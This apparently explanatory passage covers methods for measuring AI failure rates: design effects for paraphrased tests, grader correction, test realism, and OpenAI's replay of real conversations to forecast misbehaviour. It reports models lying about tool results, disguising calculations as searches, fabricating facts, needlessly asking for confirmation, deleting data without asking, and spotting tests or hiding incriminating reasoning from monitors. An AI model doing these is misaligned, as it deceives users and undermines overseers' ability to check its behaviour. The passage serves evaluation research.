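Generators repeat themselves, so a hundred scenarios may feature the same worried accountant, suspicious memo and Friday deadline. A program can find near-copies by comparing the cases' wording or their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It will miss cases that share a plot but not a setting, so someone should also read a sample and sort it by plot. If the first hundred cases contain 40 plots and the second hundred add only five, the generator has nearly run out of new plots.

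Some test sets repeat scenarios deliberately. In Bloom's original version, a diversity setting of 0.2 produces a set of 50 tests from ten scenarios, with four altered versions of each. The altered versions show whether small details affect the result, but the 50 tests shouldn't count as 50 separate situations. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for evaluations that use complex conversations, and at least 1,000 for those that use simple questions with one reply.

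Suppose a tester takes 50 seed cases and has a model write 20 paraphrases of each, for 1,000 cases in total. If the tested model fails one paraphrase, it will probably fail others from the same seed. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures how alike these results are. It is 0 if the results for two paraphrases of the same seed are no more alike than those for any two cases, and 1 if they are always the same. If the model fails 10% of cases overall and ρ = 0.5, it has a 55% chance of failing a paraphrase when it has failed another from the same seed.

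Survey statisticians use ρ to calculate the *design effect*, the factor by which related cases increase the variance of an estimate. If each seed has *m* versions, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of cases / design effect

For the 50 seeds, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95. The tester could have made 1,000 cases in better ways.

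| Seed cases | Versions of each | Design effect if ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 |

If 10% of the 1,000 paraphrases fail, a tester who treats them as independent will report a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%, but the correct interval is about 4% to 16%. Writing more paraphrases would barely narrow it, because as *m* grows the effective sample size approaches 50/ρ, which is 100 here. Adding fifty new seeds would narrow the interval far more than writing another million paraphrases of the existing ones.

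The value of 0.5 is only an example, and testers should measure the correlation for their own cases. Gupta and colleagues found that some Bloom scenarios produced the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never, whether the researchers repeated them exactly or changed small details. Scenarios with middling scores varied much more. Each extra version adds less when more of the set consists of scenarios that produce the behaviour nearly every time or almost never.

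A tester can also get the right standard error without calculating ρ, by working out the failure rate for each seed, taking the standard deviation of those 50 rates and dividing it by √50. This doesn't work if there were no failures, because the data then can't show how closely the paraphrases' results are related. In that case, it is safer to count only the seeds. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent cases would give.

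Grading each test with more judges also adds no new situations, though it reduces the effect of one judge's quirks. In the tests published with Petri 2.0, each model received 1,086 scores for every quality, but these came from 181 seed instructions. Each instruction was run with two auditors, and three judges graded each run.

### Checking the answers and the realism

People need to check whether each new case still has the right answer attached. Suppose a seed case says that the assistant has no web access, so any claim to have searched is false. If a generator adds a search tool for variety, the same claim may now be true. If 5% of the cases have wrong answers like this, a model that behaves perfectly will appear to fail 5% of the time. These errors show up when failures cluster in one type of alteration, or when reviewers who haven't seen the attached answers disagree with them. Reviewers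 should check a random sample from each method of generation, since careful translations could otherwise hide errors in carelessly recombined cases.

Altering a test case so that a different response is correct can be very informative. Anthropic's developers used Petri to study how models report wrongdoing by their employer without being asked. They found that models sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean. A test set with only toxic waste cases would not have revealed this.

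Reviewers should also judge realism by asking whether the situation could arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way if it did. Anthropic asks both questions about any striking failure an audit finds. Invented details make the second question harder to answer because they can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Developers can remove clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns contradictory results or a secret memo in the first folder the agent opens. Other clues come from the task itself. For example, a test of whether a model resists being shut down has to involve a shutdown, even if that looks suspicious.

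For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete background and added a classifier that sends back the auditor's implausible actions before the tested model sees them. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the developers thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among duller material, so some models missed them, not because they behaved better. A tester who makes cases more realistic should therefore check that the model still reaches the point where it must choose whether to misbehave, and exclude runs in which it doesn't instead of counting them as passes.

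Asking a model whether it is being tested is an unreliable way to measure a test's realism, because models also mistake real work for tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead showed a judge model one transcript from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the wrong transcript, so random guessing would give 50%. In scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible task, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system instructions, tool definitions and code.

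The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic versions. Artificial details may matter less than testers fear, at least for that model and that kind of cheating. But the judge still spotted most of the tests, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain the situation is real.

Real material helped much less in a scenario about shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed instruction, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real material then raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real users' harmful conversations. Deleting every case that looks like a test would therefore also remove some of the most dangerous real situations.

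Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, a more recent tool, is an add-on that runs the tested model inside the software of a real coding agent, with that agent's own instructions and tools. However, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found that Dish didn't reduce how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The paper also describes a method in which a copy of the tested model criticises the auditor's drafts and picks the most realistic one. The researchers acknowledge that this gives the model some influence over its own test.

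### Correcting machine grades with human ones

With thousands of generated cases, a model will have to do most of the grading, and it may grade some strata more accurately than others. Suppose the true failure rate is 4% in both English and Hausa, and the grader catches 90% of failures in each. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless English responses but 6% of harmless Hausa ones. The measured failure rates will be 4.6% for English and 9.4% for Hausa, and the developer could spend months trying to fix a difference that doesn't exist. If Hausa makes up 5% of the cases and English the rest, the grader will still agree with human reviewers 98.4% of the time overall. The fault would show up only if the grader were compared with human reviewers separately in each language.

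A small human-graded sample can correct a large machine-graded one through *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The machine grades *N* cases. People and the machine both grade another *n* cases, drawn at random from the same population. Let *f* be the machine's grade and *y* the human one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The corrected failure rate is:

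(average of f over the N cases) + (average of y − f over the n cases)

The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second is an estimate of the bias. The standard error is:

√(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n)

For example, suppose the machine grades 10,000 responses and flags 10.0% of them. People grade another 500. Among those, the machine wrongly flags 8 responses and misses 2 failures, so the average of y − f is −6/500, or −1.2 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 8.8%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. If people found 42 failures in the 500, their grades alone would give an estimate of 8.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Without the machine, people would have to grade about 1,600 responses to get the standard error down to 0.7 points.

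Unlike the earlier correction for a grader's errors, this one doesn't require separate estimates of how many failures the grader catches and how many harmless responses it flags. But it helps little when failures are rare and the grader makes many mistakes. Suppose the 500 responses contain 18 failures, and the grader catches 15 of them, misses 3 and wrongly flags 15 other responses. The grader and the humans disagree on 18 responses, as many as there are failures. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.87 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.83 from the human grades alone.

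A later refinement multiplies *f* by a weight λ in both terms, so that a poor grader counts for less:

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

In this example λ is about 0.47, which lowers the standard error to 0.66 points. With λ at zero, the method would use only the human grades, so in large samples a well-chosen λ gives an estimate at least as precise as one from those grades alone.

The human-graded cases must be a random sample, or the tester must know each case's chance of selection and weight the cases accordingly. Published checks of graders often don't meet this condition because they serve other purposes. The researchers who tested Dish checked their judge of evaluation awareness by annotating 65 transcripts, each flagged by at least one version of the judge. That sample can reveal false alarms but not instances of awareness that every version missed. The researchers also say they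 didn't check their judges of realism and concerning behaviour against human judgement.

When errors differ by stratum, the tester should apply the correction within each stratum and combine the results using the traffic shares. This requires human graders who can read every language in the set. If the cases include paraphrases, the tester should draw seeds at random, keep all the paraphrases of each one, and calculate standard errors at the seed level, since 500 human grades on 25 seeds provide much less information than 500 grades on 500 different seeds.

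### Seeing whether the new cases change the estimate

The last step is to compare old and new cases within each stratum, keeping the traffic shares unchanged. Adding 500 cases in Hausa makes the estimate for Hausa more precise, but it doesn't make Hausa speakers a larger share of deployment traffic.

Suppose the model failed 8 of 100 old cases in a stratum and fails 18 of 100 independent new ones. The 10-point difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the old cases missed some difficult situations or the generator made its cases unusually hard. The tester can first compare old and new cases that share a topic, length and set of tools. If the gap disappears, the old set had the wrong mix of these features. If it remains, the tester can use real cases withheld from the generator to check which rate is closer to the truth.

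An unchanged estimate is reassuring only if the new cases could have changed it. Another thousand paraphrases of the same seeds will nearly always give the same result as the first thousand. Cases from a different generator are a better test, because the choice of generator affects the results considerably. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for Bloom, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. The agent that conducts the conversation also affects the results. For the model instructed to become steadily more peppy, the gap from the ordinary model was about six points with Claude Opus 4.1 as the agent and only one point with GPT-5.

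A tester should therefore use at least two generators and treat the difference between their results as part of the uncertainty. If one set of cases gives a failure rate of 6% and another gives 11%, pooling them into 8.5% with a narrow interval would hide that difference. Until real cases show which generator is closer, the estimate for that stratum should be a range of 6% to 11%, and the true rate could fall outside it if both generators miss the same situations.

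## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer whose last model is already in use can test a new one on real conversations instead of writing test cases, because users have supplied millions of them. In deployment simulation, the new model writes its own replies to a sample of these conversations. If the sample is representative, the share of bad replies should be close to the failure rate after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how close the two rates are.

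### From a past conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT about a lease, then about her deposit, then whether her landlord could evict her, and finally thanked it. The developer's program picks one of her messages at random, say the question about eviction. It keeps that message and everything before it, including the old model's two earlier answers, and discards the rest. The new model then answers the question. Because the program samples messages rather than whole conversations, a conversation with forty user messages is forty times as likely to supply a case as one with a single message, which is the right proportion for estimating a rate per reply.

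Another program then audits the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any it finds to the list of known failures, writes grading instructions for each, and freezes those instructions. The graders' results on the new replies are the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the replies users received. The instructions stay frozen because a change in the grader could otherwise look like an error in the forecast.

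Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X replying in conversations that people had with model Y. Their forecast for a failure *c* is:

r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

Here r_c(X) is the failure rate once people are using model X. The formula needs no strata or weights, because a random sample contains each kind of request in proportion to how often people send it. It assumes that the new model behaves in the replay as it would in the product, and that people will have the same conversations with it as they had with the old one.

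### Forecasts for three models

The study used 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

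The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't have fitted the April forecasts to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

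The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. There were only 13 larger changes, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation got nine right and Challenging Prompts seven. The simulation was right in all five of the 13 cases where the two methods disagreed, so it is probably better, but the true gap may be much smaller than 38 percentage points. Counting small changes too, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and Challenging Prompts 16.

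Predicting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, so a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies is wrong by a factor of 2 whether the true number is 10 or 40. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that can distinguish common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

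### The registered hypotheses

The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat that assumption of no change, but it didn't. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time.

The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the no-change forecast. "Fabricated facts" means the model stated something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise.

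| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, which gives common failures most of the weight. Fabricated facts alone made the simulation's average score worse than the no-change forecast's. But it would be wrong to discard that category after seeing the results, since the simulation's score gained almost as much from its excellent forecast for lying about tools. The comparison was also affected by a typing error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts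 as 74 instead of 267.7 and so made the no-change forecast look poor. With the error in place, the chance of a result this favourable to the simulation was 20%.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the methods, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. Still, the no-change forecast can never predict an increase, and the simulation clearly indicated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

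A developer could try to combine the two by taking the level from past records and only the change from the simulation:

forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The formula gives 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the simulated rate was. For non-violent crime, the formula is less accurate than the simulation alone. It gives 8.0, while the simulation gave 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4.

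Williams and colleagues also expected the simulation to forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts could. Since the set's scores aren't rates, they fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the set) + β

The simulation beat the resulting forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, with a 4.7% probability of doing so well by chance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers found and corrected an error in their fitted lines after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved the Challenging Prompts forecasts and raised the probability from 0.6% to 4.7%. For the forecasts registered before release, the probability was 13%. The researchers no longer describe the result as confirmatory. The fitted lines are also an unreliable baseline, since each has two free parameters and was fitted to only three points.

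The remaining hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain 20 examples on average, with only a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten. The audit found nothing new, which fits the hypothesis if the audit can detect any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence that it can comes from a retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1, in which the audit found calculator hacking, the one new misbehaviour the researchers know of in the period they studied. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the audit might still have missed a rarer or subtler behaviour.

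### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser while presenting this as a search, would become much rarer with GPT-5.4. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply in conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. This is possible only after release, but it separates two sources of error:

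forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the left-hand bracket, the same model replies in the same test environment, so any difference comes from the conversations. In the right-hand bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment, such as a search tool that works differently in the replay. These differences can offset each other. If changed conversations halved a forecast and a faulty environment multiplied it by 1.8, the result would be only 10% too low, and the developer might wrongly conclude that both the conversations and the environment were fine.

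The largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But these models all belong to one family and came out within eight months of each other, and people probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. Changes in how people use a model could matter far more when it can do something its predecessor couldn't. The researchers sampled conversations from the whole period of the earlier deployment, and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

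### Whether the replay looks like a test

Real conversations should contain few of the clues that give away an artificial test. To check, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies in its own past conversations, then asked it whether each replayed conversation was a test. According to OpenAI, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

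The researchers also read the model's reasoning for signs that it was aware of being tested. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that someone might be testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of traditional alignment tests. *Metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how the model is graded or overseen, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of cases in those tests. On all three measures, the replay's results were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

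The comparison slightly favoured the method because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from the new model's predecessor, and the new model might become suspicious if it recognised that the style was not its own.

### Inventing what the tools return

Agent sessions are much harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, reading files, running programs and sending requests over the network. By the time of replay, the files have changed and the servers may give different answers. The developer also can't safely run the new model on the live systems, since it might delete the data or leak the secrets that the test is meant to protect.

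Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, in which GPT-5.4 had been the agent and GPT-5.5 was the model under test. To measure realism, they showed a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. When the simulator had no help, the judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

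The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response when the new model made the same call, and even reproduce the same lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a searchable store of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- permission to read from network services, but not to change anything

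With all four, the simulator fooled the judge 49.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's failure rates in the simulation were also similar to those in its real sessions. The near-perfect score shows only that this judge couldn't find the difference, although the researchers strengthened the judge as they improved the simulator. The simulation will probably be least realistic in the sessions a developer would most like to see, where the new model does something its predecessor never tried, because the original session then offers little guidance.

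### Later use at OpenAI

OpenAI has used the method for several later models, and its system cards show both the method's appeal and the difficulty of judging its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates were significantly biased. It also predicted more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5, but suggested that the program that removes users' identities might have caused false alarms. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its own evaluation has to assume the worst until it does. This rule is reasonable because a developer could otherwise explain away any unwelcome forecast.

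The model's successor gave OpenAI a chance to check those forecasts, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison. The April card forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. The July card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, yet found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in that category. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment rather than from better behaviour.

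In the July card, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, so that an error affecting both models equally would cancel out. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. It found no calculator hacking. Some of these changes may be noise. OpenAI counted a change as significant if a change that large had less than a 10% probability of occurring by chance, and didn't correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two could still meet that threshold by chance.

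When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with the same model, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the environment, so they don't show whether users would bring GPT-5.6 Sol the same conversations.

The card also includes a rough check on coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. The card gives no numbers for this comparison. Some of the replayed sessions also came from staff already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

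For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged seriously objectionable actions 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 70%. But even though the tasks came from real work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions.

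OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and the reduction was 57%. This is reassuring only if a model that suspects a test says so. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognised, but the card doesn't estimate how much.

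### Using public conversations instead

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outside researchers can't repeat any of this. The obvious substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies.

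Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would show a given failure less often 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. That is poor for choosing between two models on one kind of failure, but respectable given that the conversations are two or three years old and were held with much weaker models.

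A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two more models and examined where WildChat is a poor substitute for deployment data. The correlation between WildChat's rates and the real ones was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as lying about tools, as in the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outsider could reasonably use WildChat to estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not how often an agent misreports its work.

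Replaying WildChat conversations can still reveal a failure that was absent from the originals. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in the replay as in real use, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when looking for dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

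They then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, asking GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This is surprising because one method uses ordinary chat and the other tries to provoke serious misconduct. Perhaps ordinary chat reveals how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll say Petri's overall score may instead reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right.

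OpenAI's judge might also be biased towards OpenAI's models. The researchers repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and found almost no change, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. A judge from a different company would be a better test.

No other AI laboratory appears to have published a replication on its own traffic. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the bank Nubank simulates customers before it changes its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have exposed faulty tool calls and a misconfigured server. The bank uses them to screen out bad versions but relies on live results to decide what to deploy, so the paper offers no evidence about whether a simulation can predict a failure rate of a few in 100,000.

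### What the replay leaves out

The forecasts cover only the kinds of traffic that the developer samples. OpenAI left out business traffic, which has its own instructions, tools and users, and temporary chats, which people may choose because the subject is sensitive. If a failure is ten times as common in the excluded traffic as in the rest, and the excluded traffic makes up 20% of the total, the overall rate will be 2.8 times the forecast, even if the forecast is perfect for the sampled traffic.

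The developer can't fill this gap by sampling every conversation, because users who withhold permission have a right to be left out. Removing names and account details protects the other users but makes the results somewhat less accurate. The developer can publish its forecasts and the rates it later observed, but outsiders can't check them against the private conversations, so they have to trust the developer's sample and graders.

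The new model also writes only one reply, so the simulation can't show how a user would have responded to it. Suppose the new model flatters users slightly more than the old one did, so they confide in it more, and after thirty messages some of them depend on it. The replay would miss this gradual change because the new model would join at message thirty of a conversation that the old model had shaped. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That may hold for most of their 20 categories but not for harms that develop gradually. Emotional reliance, for example, was about three times as common with GPT-5.4 as they had forecast, although nobody has shown that simulating only one reply was the reason.

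New tools create a similar gap. If a developer gives its next model access to users' bank accounts, last month's conversations will contain no requests to move money. Sampling more of them wouldn't help, so the developer would have to write such requests or run a small trial. People also ask more of a model as they learn what it can do, so a forecast from old conversations is most reliable for a modest update to an existing product.

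Even when a failure can occur in the sampled conversations, it may be too rare to appear. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, but they haven't yet tested this as part of their method.

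## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

To measure a failure too rare to appear in a replay, a developer needs either millions more conversations or some extra knowledge. The developer might know which conversations are likely to go wrong, how close the model comes to failing on requests it handles correctly, or how to build a version of the model that fails more often. A different statistical method uses each kind of knowledge, and each method gives a wrong estimate if the knowledge is wrong.

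### Rare replies and rare requests

The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that one sampled reply from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The failure rate in deployment is the average of this probability over all the requests users send. An average of one in 100,000 could mean that every request has that chance of a bad reply, or that one request in 100,000 always gets a bad reply and the others never do.

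A random sample of conversations looks much the same whether a failure can occur on any request or only on rare ones, but a tester should handle the two cases differently. If any request can go wrong, the tester can take a few requests and sample thousands of replies to each. If only one request in 100,000 goes wrong, sampling more replies to the others will never reveal the failure.

A single reply to a request can miss much of how a model might respond, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models with public weights 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public evaluation set. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled replies with one reply built by choosing the most likely word at each step.

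| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single replies, but Llama did worse over 10,000 replies. Some of the increase over 10,000 replies may come from grader errors. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000 harmless replies. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits this explanation, because even if every flag for that model was a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be only about one in 50,000. The rate could still be higher for models that word their refusals differently.

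### Oversampling risky conversations

When a developer knows roughly what kind of conversation produces a failure, the simplest way to estimate the failure's rate is to test far more conversations of that kind and weight the results by their share of traffic.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and 90% of those failures fall in a stratum that makes up 1% of traffic, such as conversations about mixing medicines. A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average. In the stratum, the failure rate is 0.9 × (1/100,000) / 0.01, or 9 in 10,000, so a sample of 10,000 conversations from the stratum would contain about nine. To find nine failures by uniform sampling, the developer would need about 900,000 conversations.

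Multiplying the stratum's failure rate by its 1% share of traffic gives 0.9 failures per 100,000 conversations. With nine failures observed, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. This estimates the stratum's contribution well but doesn't cover the other 99% of traffic. If the developer also tested 10,000 ordinary conversations and found no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be 30 failures per 100,000 for that traffic, thirty times the true overall rate. Lowering that bound to one per 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary conversations.

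Oversampling is therefore much better at showing that a failure is at least so common than at showing that it is no more common than that. The same problem affects how to divide a fixed budget. The standard error of the overall rate is smallest when the number of cases from each stratum is proportional to:

wₕ√(rₕ(1 − rₕ))

Here wₕ is the stratum's share of traffic and rₕ is its failure rate. In the example, this puts only 23% of the cases in the risky stratum and 77% in ordinary traffic. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 1.3 failures per 100,000, compared with 3.2 for a uniform sample. If the developer put all 10,000 cases in the risky stratum and assumed that the rest of traffic had no failures, the typical error would be only 0.3. The large gain comes from that assumption, which the sample can't confirm because it includes no ordinary traffic.

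The table shows what happens when the developer makes this assumption but has chosen the stratum badly. In every row, the true rate is one failure per 100,000 and the stratum has 1% of traffic.

| Share of all failures that fall in the stratum | Expected failures in 10,000 cases | Average estimate of the overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
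| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, the stratum is no riskier than average traffic, so sampling from it doesn't help the developer, who will probably report a failure rate of zero.

Adding a small sample of ordinary traffic makes the estimate correct on average, but almost every individual estimate will still be badly wrong. Suppose the stratum contains 10% of the failures, and the developer tests 9,000 cases from it and 1,000 from the rest. There is a 0.9% chance of a failure among the 1,000 ordinary cases. Because those cases represent 99% of traffic, a single failure among them would raise the estimate to about 100 per 100,000. If none of them fails, the estimate will usually be far below 1 per 100,000.

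Developers can check how many failures a stratum captures by using failures found in other ways, such as through user complaints. If 18 of 20 past incidents fall in the stratum, it probably contains between 68% and 99% of all failures, provided that users are equally likely to complain about every kind of failure. Developers can also avoid a sharp boundary by having a classifier that needs little compute score every conversation for risk. They then sample each conversation with a known probability that rises with its score, and count each failure as 1 divided by that probability. Every conversation needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will omit part of the traffic.

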